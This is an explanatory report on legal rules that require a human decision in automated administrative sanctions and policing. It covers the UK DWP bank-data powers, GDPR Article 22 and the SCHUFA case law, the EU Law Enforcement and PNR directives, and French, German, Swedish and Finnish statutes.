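# Legal requirements for human decision-makers in policing and administrative sanctions

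## What a human-decision rule is and where such rules are written

A human-decision rule is a legal or policy requirement that a person make, approve or be able to stop a decision that a machine could make alone. Legislatures, courts, city councils and ministries have written such rules, mostly for cases where the state uses force against someone or takes something from them. Some govern arrests and weapons. Many more govern administrative sanctions, the penalties that an agency rather than a criminal court imposes, such as a fine, a benefit debt or a lost licence. Such rules are older than current AI. A 1988 US statute required federal agencies to check the results of a computer match before cutting anyone's benefits.

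The effect of a human-decision rule depends on where in the process it puts a person, what that person can do there, and how easy the rule is to repeal.

### A benefit penalty from flag to collection

Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, has an upper savings limit of £16,000. Since May 2026, the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 has allowed the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to order banks to report the accounts of claimants whose savings exceed that limit.

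At the detection stage, an authorised DWP official sends the bank an "eligibility verification notice", which a senior civil servant must approve. The notice contains criteria but no names. The bank searches the accounts that receive the benefit, along with the same holders' other accounts, and returns each matching holder's details and how the account met the criteria. People choose the criteria, but nobody has to look at an individual claimant before the bank flags them. An error at this stage can quickly affect many claimants. Big Brother Watch and JUSTICE, two British campaign groups, note in their *Joint Briefing on Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill* (2025) that the tax authority froze child benefit after a data error wrongly flagged 23,000 families as having travelled abroad.

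DWP matches the account to the claimant and checks the flag against its own records. The flag may have an innocent explanation, such as a compensation payment that the benefit rules disregard. In its *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026), DWP promises that "DWP staff will always take the decision" on further enquiries and on any outcome that may affect the award. Staff decide whether to demand more information, suspend payments, or revise the past award and so create a debt. Where the evidence of fraud is clear, they also decide whether to offer a penalty as an alternative to prosecution. The penalty is half the overpayment, capped at £5,000, so a £4,000 overpayment brings a further £2,000. A claimant who refuses the offer risks prosecution.

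DWP does not tell account holders each time a bank reports them. When it needs to verify something, it contacts the claimant and explains which information prompted this. In *Benefits and banks* (2026), a Child Poverty Action Group article for welfare advisers, Ruby Sullivan points out that the Act contains no duty to make further enquiries before a suspension, and that the Code leaves the process unclear. An officer who does ask may hear things that are not in any database, for instance that the claimant holds the savings as trustee for a relative.

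A claimant who disputes a decision on entitlement must first ask DWP to reconsider it and can then appeal to a tribunal. A claimant whose payments are suspended has no such right. They can tell DWP that the suspension is causing hardship or ask a court for judicial review, but payments remain stopped in the meantime. Under the same legislation, by contrast, a bank that DWP fines for ignoring a notice pays nothing until the tribunal has ruled on its appeal.

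If a debtor has left the benefit system and DWP cannot recover the money from wages, it can order a bank to take the debt from the debtor's account. Under its draft code for these orders, DWP first notifies the bank, then notifies the debtor and allows time for representations. It considers these, makes a decision and leaves a period for review before collecting the money. For debts of at least £1,000, DWP can also seek a driving ban, but a court decides whether to impose one, according to DWP's factsheet on debt recovery.

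Part 1 of the *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025*, which covers fraud against public bodies outside tax and social security, follows much the same order for its civil penalties: procedural rights, a penalty decision notice, review, a penalty notice, and appeal. These stages are a useful checklist for any sanction, because a rule that requires a person at one stage may leave the others to software.

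### Where the person stands

Suppose DWP's software could not suspend a payment until an officer approved it. The officer would be a *human in the loop*, because the system cannot act until a person approves. If the software instead suspended payments every night by itself while an officer watched the list and could cancel any entry, the officer would be a *human on the loop*, someone who watches and can interrupt a system that acts by itself. If the officer were off sick, the first system would suspend no payments that day, while the second would suspend every payment on the list.

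Neither label establishes whether a person really decides. An officer who has to clear three hundred flags in a morning, sees only the bank balance and cannot reject a flag is formally in the loop but contributes nothing to the decision. The suspension is still a *solely automated decision*, one that the agency reaches without *meaningful human involvement*. Meaningful human involvement requires participation by a person who has the authority, the information and the time to change the outcome. A senior manager with full authority but only two seconds per case therefore fails the test, as does a well-informed clerk without authority.

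The *human veto* is a person's practical power to stop an enforcement action before it takes effect. An officer who can decline to suspend a payment has this power, as does a court that hears an application for a driving ban. A tribunal that restores a benefit months after DWP cut it does not, because the claimant has already gone without the money. An appeal works as a veto only if it delays enforcement, which a bank's appeal does but a claimant's challenge to a suspension does not.

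### What the person is there for

People who defend these rules have four different purposes in mind, and a rule that serves one can fail another.

The most familiar purpose of these rules is to have a person judge the individual case. Criteria such as "more than £16,000" are crude, and Sullivan lists facts that the Code omits: money that a claimant holds in trust for others, and wages and benefits that count as capital only once the period they cover has ended. A person can notice when the criteria do not suit a case, but a program with better data could too, so a rule that rests on this purpose alone becomes harder to justify as software improves.

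Another reason to require a human decision is that when a penalty is wrong, the claimant, a court or a parliamentary committee needs somebody to answer for it. But a person can be responsible without making the decision. In Britain, section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* allows "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make benefit decisions, so an officer answers for the computer without having looked at the case.

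Respect for the person affected is harder to measure. On this view, the state owes someone whose income it stops a hearing by another person, who can follow an explanation and reply to it, even if software would have reached the same result. One objection is that a hurried official with a template letter also shows little respect, and that some claimants would prefer a quick and correct answer from a machine. This objection has force against bad procedure, but much less against the representation window in the collection stage, where an official must consider what the debtor says before deciding.

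The last purpose is to keep someone in the process who can refuse to enforce. An officer may see that thousands of flags come from one faulty data feed and stop processing them, or may think an order unjust and decline to carry it out. Software does what its operator sets it to do in every case, at no extra cost. This reason would hold even if the software were perfectly accurate, because it concerns rules that are applied correctly but ought not to be applied. However, the discretion that lets an official refuse a cruel order also lets officials spare friends or pursue enemies.

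The stage at which a rule should require human involvement depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to ensure human judgment, a person must make the decision while consulting the case file. A rule meant to give someone the chance to refuse can involve that person at any point before the sanction takes effect, but must protect them from reprisal.

### Where the rule is written

DWP's promise that staff will always decide is in the Code, not the Act, and Parliament argued over whether it should be in the Act. The House of Lords passed an amendment under which a bank flag alone would not be reasonable grounds for suspicion and a DWP officer of appropriate seniority would have to review the information. Big Brother Watch and JUSTICE urged MPs to keep it. Ministers had already added wording to ensure that DWP would look at other information too, but the groups argued that a complex algorithm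 can look at several sources as easily as one.

The minister, Andrew Western, asked the Commons to reject the amendment. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill*, he said that it could weaken the evidential weight of bank data, would legislate for an officer's state of mind, and would undermine the principle that DWP staff take decisions on the Secretary of State's behalf. The government instead offered a duty to have regard to all relevant information before demanding information, suspending a payment or changing an earlier decision. The opposition's spokesperson welcomed this as an explicit guarantee of review by a qualified human officer.

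Only the Code firmly promises that a human will be involved. The legislation mentions an authorised officer only for demands for information. It places the duty for suspensions and revised awards on the Secretary of State, whose benefit decisions a computer may make under the 1998 Act. Together, the two Acts appear to allow a program to weigh everything in DWP's records and then suspend a payment by itself, although data protection law may restrict this. A breach of the Code does not in itself expose DWP to legal proceedings, though courts can admit the Code as evidence.

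Under American law on computer matching, an agency must verify the information from a match before using it to deny, suspend or end a federal benefit. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Data Integration and Individual Rights* explains that manual investigation is one of two ways to do this. The Social Security Administration (1997) tells its staff to verify the data independently and give advance notice. As an alternative, the agency's Data Integrity Board, a panel of senior officials, can dispense with independent verification for certain data on identity and benefit amounts. This power is close to a *waiver*, an official's power to set a rule aside in a particular case, but it covers a whole class of data at once. Agencies have also disagreed about how far the law reaches. The Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection* reports that the Government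 Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, attributed this partly to unclear guidance.

Human-decision rules appear in at least seven legal forms, and the effort it takes to change them varies enormously.

| Form | Example | Who can change it | By what vote or signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution: no state may take liberty or property without due process, the guarantee of fair procedure | Congress and the states; the Supreme Court, by reinterpretation | Two-thirds of each house, then three-quarters of the states; or five of nine justices |
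| Statute | US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 | Congress and the president | A majority of each house and a signature, or two-thirds of each house over a veto |
| EU regulation | General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22, on solely automated decisions | European Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | A majority in the Parliament; in the Council normally 15 of 27 states with 65% of the EU's population |
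| Statutory code of practice | DWP's Code on bank data | The Secretary of State | Public consultation, then presentation to Parliament; no vote to approve it |
| City ordinance | San Francisco's rules on police robots | Board of Supervisors and mayor | Six of eleven supervisors and the mayor's signature, or eight supervisors over a veto |
| Executive directive | US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons | The department's leadership | One signature |
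| Court settlement | Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams: no arrest on a facial recognition match alone | The city and the other party | Both signatures; a judge can enforce the terms while the court keeps jurisdiction |

San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let police robots use deadly force and reversed the decision a week later. A constitutional convention could not reverse itself that quickly. But the form that is hardest to change is not always the best place for a rule. In the DWP case, the Act contains a vague duty, while the precise promise appears in a form that is easier to change. A claimant would want the precise wording in the Act.

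### How much time a rule adds

Many of these rules will probably not last for ever, so it helps to ask how long they postpone automation. Three dates are needed. Call *A* the day on which an agency could act without a person, because the system works and nothing but the rule stands in the way. Call *W* the day on which the agency would have begun to do so had the rule not existed. Call *R* the day on which it does so with the rule in place. The total wait is *R* − *A*. The rule's own contribution is

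*delay* = *R* − *W*.

If software is ready in January 2027 and the agency starts using it without people in January 2030, the wait is three years. If the agency would have needed a year of testing anyway, the rule accounts for only two of them. Leaving out *W* would attribute delays from slow procurement and cautious pilots to the rule. DWP, for example, is starting its bank checks with a small number of institutions to refine the criteria and reduce false positives, and it would probably test automatic suspensions the same way even without the rule.

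Human review also adds time to each case. DWP aims to act on bank data promptly, for example within a month, and a slow review costs money when the flag is right. By DWP's figures, benefit overpayments came to £9.5 billion in 2024 to 2025. Agencies can avoid this delay by automating, which accounts for much of the pressure on the rule.

The *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations* (2025) brought the bank powers into force two months after the Act passed, in early February 2026. DWP could not send a notice until its Code was in force, and it published the Code on 14 May. The duty to issue a code therefore delayed the powers by at most about three months, and by less if DWP would not have been ready in February. The promise that staff will always decide could be removed by revising the Code. The first Code appeared a little over five months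 after Royal Assent, and nothing in the procedure for revising it would obviously take longer.

*R* is also the day on which people stop deciding in practice, even if the text still requires them to. If officers come to approve every flag they see, that day has arrived, though no vote or signature marks it.

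## Checking whether the GDPR requires a human decision

In the European Union, an agency whose officers approve every flag a computer system raises may be breaking the law, even if a person signs each decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions by companies and public bodies. Anyone checking whether a decision complies with Article 22 can ask five questions in order.

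1. *Is there a decision?* The GDPR does not define the word. It covers acts that change a person's legal position and acts that affect the person about as seriously.
2. *Does the decision rest solely on automated processing?* If there is meaningful human involvement, it does not.
3. *Does it have legal effects, or affect the person in a similarly significant way?* The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.
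4. *Does an exception apply?* There are three: the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation, EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented.
5. *Are the safeguards in place?* The person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

If the answer to any of the first three questions is "no", Article 22 does not apply to the decision, though the rest of the GDPR still does. If all three answers are "yes", the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies and the safeguards are in place. An organisation can base an automated decision on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in both cases.

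### From French law to Article 22

In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed a French government plan, known as SAFARI, to link citizens' files through a single identity number. The outcry led to France's data protection law of January 1978. Article 2 barred courts from using an automated profile of someone's personality as a basis for any decision that assessed human behaviour. Administrative and private bodies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision.

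The 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the weaker of these two rules to all member states. Its Article 15 required each state to give people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing that evaluated personal aspects, such as creditworthiness or conduct. It allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. The GDPR added explicit consent to the exceptions and, as a regulation, applies directly in every member state.

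The GDPR also dropped a limit in the French law and the Directive, which covered only automated assessments of a person's character or personal traits. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing, "including profiling", so on its wording it applies when software fines someone simply because a permit has expired. An agency could still argue for the narrower scope by citing the preamble, which describes decisions "evaluating personal aspects".

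### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Member states interpreted the Directive's "right" in different ways. Germany prohibited organisations from basing such decisions solely on automated processing. Britain's Data Protection Act 1998 instead let a person demand human involvement by writing to the organisation, which could otherwise automate the decision fully.

Article 22 kept the word "right", and lawyers disagreed about whether people had to invoke it. Suppose a city's software issues 10,000 fines and 200 people object to the lack of a human decision. If Article 22 is a right that people must invoke, the city can comply by giving those 200 a human decision, and the other 9,800 fines stand. If it is a prohibition, all 10,000 fines are unlawful from the start unless an exception applies, and a regulator can act without a complaint.

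Those who thought people had to invoke Article 22 of the GDPR could cite its wording and its place in the chapter on individual rights. They could also cite the EU's 2016 directive on police data, adopted on the same day as the GDPR, which uses the word "prohibited" in the equivalent rule. From this they could argue that the legislature would have written an explicit ban in the GDPR if it had wanted one.

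The exceptions are the best argument for reading Article 22 as a prohibition. Where a contract or consent justifies an automated decision, the person can still demand human intervention. If people outside the exceptions had only that right, the exceptions would make almost no difference. Organisations would also have no reason to seek explicit consent, since they could proceed until somebody objected. The EU's data protection regulators adopted the prohibition reading in guidelines they revised in 2018.

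The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the dispute in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores usually called SCHUFA. The judgment describes Article 22 as "a prohibition in principle" that nobody has to invoke individually.

### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks, landlords and others. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to let her see her data and to erase incorrect entries. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

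OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018 and lost. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

The CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. As for the score's effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was insufficient.

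The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method to the applicant, and the bank could not do so because it generally did not know the method.

A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, notes that the judgment depends heavily on the Wiesbaden court's finding of fact. The same score might not count as a decision if the lender treated it as one consideration among several. The judgment sets no threshold between "almost all cases" and something less. The judges also did not have to consider how much a human must do before a decision is no longer solely automated, because they were examining SCHUFA's calculation, not the work of the bank's staff.

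After the ruling, SCHUFA needed an exception to the prohibition. The only possible one was a provision of German data protection law. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this provision was valid, because it regulated the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the German court, but noted that without a valid legal basis SCHUFA would automatically breach the prohibition.

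### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what explanation the person can demand

A person who wants to contest an automated decision needs to know how the software reached it. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the CJEU explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency claimed trade secrecy, lost in court in 2019, and provided nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the court's decision, considered that the agency had done enough. The information the agency had sent CK suggested, contrary to the assessment, that her credit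 standing was very good.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other people's scores from the surrounding twelve months to check them against. The CJEU instead required the organisation to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

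Trade secrets do not remove the duty. An organisation that claims secrecy must give the protected information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever access would reveal a business secret, and the judges held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

In March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a score that uses 12 criteria instead of about 250 and that consumers can recalculate themselves, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms* (2026).

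### Proving that the rule applies

The prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it, but a person who sues must still show that it covered their case. In its *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025), the Munich appeal court (OLG München) took the view that Article 22 does not protect people against the mere creation of a score. Someone who wants a court to stop the scoring must show that a business based its decision about them at least largely on the score, which is difficult because rejected customers can rarely see how a bank decides.

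Germany's Federal Court of Justice eased this problem on 21 October 2026. Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores, and the Dresden appeal court had ordered it to disclose how it weighted the main factors. The federal judges overturned that ruling because the Dresden court had not established that any of the four had suffered a significant disadvantage. But they lowered the burden of proof. As Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) explains, if a company's refusal follows shortly after SCHUFA has sent it the score, courts will presume that the score was decisive. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the judges found SCHUFA's 2023 answers insufficiently transparent, and that the cases go back to Dresden.

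*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts"), a commentary published on the German site netzpolitik.org, objects that people can now inspect the scoring method only after it has harmed them. This is a drawback because errors may go unnoticed until someone loses a flat or a loan, but it is hard to avoid under the SCHUFA judgment, which treats a score as a decision only when someone relies on it. However, Reuters reports that a German law taking effect on 20 November 2026 will require SCHUFA to explain its methods whether or not the person has suffered a disadvantage.

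The pending CJEU case C-568/25 concerns two further uncertainties. An Austrian consumer association sued Universal Versand, a mail-order company that receives 50,000 to 60,000 orders a month. Its system rates known customers red, yellow or green when they want to pay by invoice or instalments. Red means automatic refusal, though the customer can still pay by card or PayPal. Green means acceptance, and an employee decides the yellow cases.

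In its request for a preliminary ruling, *Verzoek om een prejudiciële beslissing* (2025), the Austrian Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof) first asks whether losing a payment method is a significant effect. It is inclined to think not, as long as reasonable alternatives remain. It also asks whether "necessary for a contract" means that the automation itself must be necessary, or only the credit check. The lower courts accepted that the number of orders made human checks impossible and that customers expected an instant answer. If high volume is enough to make automation necessary, large organisations will find it easier than small ones to do without human decisions. The European Commission's proposed rewriting of Article 22 would settle the question of necessity in favour of automation.

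### A city fine, step by step

Suppose a city in the EU fines owners who let flats to tourists without a permit. Software compares rental listings with the permit register and proposes a €600 fine, which a clerk confirms.

The agency must first check that the GDPR applies. The 2016 directive on police data governs authorities that deal with criminal offences, and EU law can treat a fine as criminal even if national law calls it administrative. The directive allows a solely automated decision with adverse legal effects only where a law authorises it, so a contract or consent is not enough. This section assumes that the housing agency has no role in criminal enforcement and that the GDPR applies.

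**Is there a decision?** The fine notice is clearly a decision. If the city instead bought risk scores from an outside company and fined nearly everyone above a certain score, the company's score could be a decision too, as in SCHUFA.

**Is it solely automated?** The answer depends on what the clerk does.

| The clerk's role | Solely automated? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None: the software sends notices overnight | Yes | Nobody takes part |
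| Confirms notices in batches but cannot reject one | Yes | No authority |
| Can reject a notice but sees only a name and an amount | Yes | No information |
| Can reject a notice and open the file, but has ten seconds per case | Almost certainly | No time |
| Reads the listing, the permit record and the owner's reply, and can drop or reduce the fine | No | The clerk decides |
| Looks at a fine only if the owner objects | Yes | The review comes after the decision |
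| Decides doubtful cases while the software fines the clear ones | Yes for clear cases, no for doubtful ones | The test applies to each decision, not to the system as a whole |

The regulators' 2018 guidelines support these answers. They require a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token gesture is not enough. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, a lawyers' note from August 2026, also describes routine approval of a system's recommendation as unlikely to be enough.

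Review only after an objection is the arrangement an agency is most likely to mistake for a human decision, because a person does look at some cases. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to Cash.Online's *Der teuerste Satz des Jahres lautet* (2026). Between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or persistently low ratings, without prior human review. Uber is contesting the fine and points to the opportunities drivers had for review and objection. Those opportunities count as safeguards, but they do not make the original deactivation a human decision.

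The hardest case is a clerk who has enough time and information but confirms 99 proposals out of 100. Cash.Online reasonably treats a correction rate near zero as a warning sign, but the rate alone proves little, because a careful clerk would also confirm 99 if the software were right 99 times out of 100. The test is whether the clerk relies on the proposal or reaches the same result by checking the file, and the best evidence is how the clerk handled the cases that the software got wrong. The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies, so the city has to produce this evidence. It should record which documents the clerk opened, how long the clerk spent and which proposals the clerk changed.

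The fine has legal effects because it creates a debt, whatever its amount. The legal effects would be less clear if the software only chose which flats inspectors should visit first.

**Does an exception apply?** The city has no contract with the owner that requires the fine. Consent must be freely given, and few owners would freely agree to let software fine them. The remaining exception is a law that authorises the automated decision and lays down safeguards. A statute that only empowers the city to fine owners is probably not enough. Some countries have passed laws that authorise automated administrative decisions. If no such law applies to this city, every fine in the "yes" rows of the table is unlawful, whether or not the owner objects.

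**Are the safeguards in place?** When a decision relies on the contract or consent exception, Article 22 guarantees human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a way to contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards, but the CJEU held in SCHUFA that they must include at least these three. The organisation must also use sound statistical methods, correct errors and prevent discrimination.

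The owner can then demand an explanation that meets the Dun & Bradstreet standard. The city might write that the software found the flat on a rental site on 3 May, found no permit in the register for that date, and would not have proposed a fine if the permit had started by then. An owner who renewed on time would see that the register was out of date. However, Article 22 does not require the city to wait for the review before collecting the fine. Unless national law suspends payment, the owner can have the fine corrected afterwards, but no person has to approve it before the city collects it.

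An agency can avoid these duties by giving the clerk a real decision to make, but the owner may then lose the right to an explanation of the software's logic, which is certain only for decisions within Article 22. The owner may have to rely on national administrative law for the reasons behind the fine, even if the clerk agreed with the software.

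## Automating police and administrative decisions by statute in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive, applies when police, prosecutors or other competent authorities use personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute criminal offences, or to carry out criminal penalties. The GDPR does not cover this work, but it does apply when the same police force uses data to hire staff. Each member state has to write an EU directive into national law, so officers work under the national version.

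### Article 11 and Article 22 compared

Article 11 of the directive, headed *Automated individual decision-making*, is the police counterpart of Article 22 of the GDPR.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A "right", which the CJEU reads as a prohibition | An express prohibition that each state must enact |
| Effects covered | Legal effects, or similarly significant ones | *Adverse* legal effects, or significant ones |
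| Exceptions | Contract, authorising law, explicit consent | Authorising law only |
| Minimum safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to state one's view, a way to contest the decision | Human intervention |
| Sensitive data | Only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest, and with safeguards | Only with suitable safeguards |
| Discriminatory profiling | No separate ban | Ban on profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data |

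The missing exceptions make Article 11 stricter for police forces, which cannot automate a decision on their own initiative or by asking the suspect to consent. A parliament has much more freedom. It can authorise almost any automated police decision if the law contains appropriate safeguards, and the only safeguard that Article 11 specifies is a right to obtain human intervention. On that wording, a statute could let software freeze a suspect's bank account overnight and give the suspect a human reviewer in the morning. Such a law might still breach the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires any interference with privacy to be proportionate.

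The preamble to the Law Enforcement Directive also mentions a chance to state one's view, an explanation and a way to challenge the decision, but preambles do not bind states as articles do. The CJEU held in SCHUFA that laws authorising automated decisions under the GDPR must provide for human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a way to challenge the decision. It is unclear whether the same minimum applies to police laws. The UK enacted Article 11 while it was a member state but has since adopted looser police provisions.

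### Passenger records: a human check that no law can waive

EU law is stricter about airline passengers. A separate 2016 directive covers passenger name records (PNR), the data airlines collect when people book. Airlines send the records for flights into and out of the EU to a passenger information unit in each member state. Before a flight arrives or departs, the unit's software compares every passenger with databases of wanted people and with criteria the unit has set in advance. Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's passenger data law, and the country's Constitutional Court referred the case to the CJEU.

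In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the PNR Directive but interpreted it narrowly. The court noted that staff who individually reviewed the automated matches in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of six of the people identified had been matched wrongly.

Even very accurate software can produce such a figure. If 10 passengers in a million are wanted, and the software finds all 10 but also flags one in every 20,000 of the others, it flags about 50 innocent people. Five out of six matches are then wrong, even though the software has cleared 99.995% of the innocent passengers. The share of wrong matches grows as wanted people become rarer.

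*Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, an article by the digital rights network EDRi, argues that this error rate should have been enough to show that the method is unsuitable. The judges reasoned that the system had already identified passengers who presented a risk, and that its suitability "essentially depends" on the human check working properly. A Verfassungsblog commentary from May 2023 points out that they did not say how many false matches would be too many. The figure suggests that the reviewers were making real decisions, since they rejected most of the software's matches, but it does not show how many matches they wrongly confirmed or how many wanted people the software missed.

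The judgment is unusually specific about what the reviewers must do:

- They review every match individually, by non-automated means, and pass it on only if it gives rise to a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime.
- They hold back a match if they have reason to believe that the processing led to a discriminatory result.
- They work from clear and objective criteria, which the state must ensure that the unit sets.
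- The unit documents the review, so that others can check whether it was lawful.

The police may not take an adverse decision solely because of the automated result. Unlike Article 11, this prohibition has no exception for national laws. Where the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must give preference to the reviewer.

The passenger must also be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work, well enough to decide whether to go to court, but the authorities need not reveal the criteria at that stage. In court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, infers a duty to notify people of positive matches. The Verfassungsblog commentary reads the judgment similarly and adds that most national laws contain no such duty.

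The PNR Directive requires criteria to be "pre-determined". The judges concluded that this rules out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weights they give them, without human intervention or review. They also reasoned that opaque software might make it impossible to understand why a passenger matched, which would undermine both the human review and the passenger's right to go to court. A model that engineers train once, check and then freeze might avoid the first objection because it does not change its own criteria, but it could still face the second if nobody can explain its matches.

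### France: control over the algorithm

France had adopted a similar limit for ordinary administration four years earlier. A 2018 law allowed agencies to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. A group of senators challenged it, but the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, upheld the provision in its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018).

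The Council relied on the conditions in the law. The agency must tell the person that an algorithm made the decision and explain the algorithm's main features on request. If it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it cannot use the algorithm as the sole basis for a decision. It also cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that processes sensitive data. The person can appeal to the agency, which must then decide without relying solely on the algorithm. The agency must control the algorithm well enough to explain in detail, and in an intelligible form, how it treated the person. The Council concluded from this last condition that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation.

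This leaves some room for machine learning, since an agency could validate each new version before using it, but the agency would still have to explain each decision in detail. An amendment on this point in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, targeted deep learning that an agency can no longer explain.

The rapporteur of the Sénat, the upper house, had proposed limiting automation to decisions that strictly apply legal rules to facts already established on another basis. The final law did not include this limit, so French agencies may automate decisions that involve individual assessment, as long as they define the rules and criteria in advance.

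### Germany: no automation where there is discretion

The Sénat's idea resembles Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, which allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the agency has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An agency has *discretion* if the law lets it choose what to do once the legal conditions are met, for example whether to revoke a licence. It has a *margin of assessment* if the law leaves it to judge whether the conditions are met, and courts review that judgment only to a limited extent, as with exam marks.

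Section 35a does not itself authorise any automated decision. In *Germany*, a chapter in a comparative study of automated administration, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) name only a few uses so far, such as broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration. The section's two conditions are meant to ensure that the legislature decides which procedures are suitable and that courts can fully review any decision that is automated.

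The discretion test can be hard to apply. A law may require an agency to refuse an application if a "prevailing public interest" stands in the way. The agency then has no discretion, and a court can review its decision in full, but software cannot easily weigh public interests. A law may also grant discretion in general terms even though only one outcome is lawful in a particular case, and automation may then be allowed. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe a third situation as borderline, in which the agency has bound itself by internal guidelines on how to use its discretion. If such guidelines were enough to permit automation, an agency could meet the test by writing its own rules.

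Other parts of German law use a looser test. Tax offices and social security agencies may automate a decision unless the individual case gives them reason to involve an official. In tax cases, an official steps in if risk software flags the return, if the office selects it for a random check, or if the taxpayer asks for it in a special field on the form. Of these three triggers, the tax office doesn't control only the taxpayer's request. Bavaria's 2022 digital law doesn't bar agencies from automating discretionary decisions, but they must check their algorithms regularly and offer advice and hearings in person.

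In Germany, an unlawfully automated decision usually remains valid until someone challenges it, and a court may disregard the breach if it clearly made no difference to the outcome. The agency cannot repair the decision by having an official approve it afterwards, so it has to start a new procedure. If the law required discretion, the fault is more serious because nobody exercised it, and the decision may be void.

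### Sweden: general permission

Under section 28 of Sweden's 2017 Administrative Procedure Act, one official may take a decision alone, several may take it together, or the agency may automate it. The section does not mention discretion. It also lists none of the safeguards that the GDPR requires in a law authorising automated decisions, so these have to come from the rest of the Act, such as the duty to give reasons, or from special legislation. The Swedish Transport Agency's *Automated decisions* explains that the agency bases its automated decisions on special rules such as the Congestion Tax Act.

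Swedish agencies have automated decisions since the 1970s, long before Sweden passed this law, according to Riksrevisionen, the national audit office. The 13 agencies that answered its survey took 148 million decisions in 2019, of which 121 million (82%) were fully automated. The auditors warned that agencies may have cut manual checks too far, that responsibility for automated processes was sometimes unclear, and that the agencies lacked readable documentation of how the processes worked.

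Finland took a middle course in 2023 with *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen*, an amendment to its Administrative Procedure Act. It allows software to decide a case by preset rules if the case contains no circumstances that the agency has judged in advance to need individual consideration. The agency sorts types of circumstances, whereas the German test depends on whether the statute as a whole grants discretion. The Finnish approach is more precise, but the agency that does the sorting also saves money by automating.

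### Banning automation or permitting it with review

A new rule can ban the automation of discretionary decisions, as Germany does, or permit it with a right of review, as France does.

The argument for banning the automation of discretionary decisions is that legislatures grant discretion because they cannot foresee every case. Software that applies the same criteria to everyone decides cases in advance, so nobody considers what is unusual about the person. A ban also requires an official to be involved before the sanction takes effect, which protects people who never complain.

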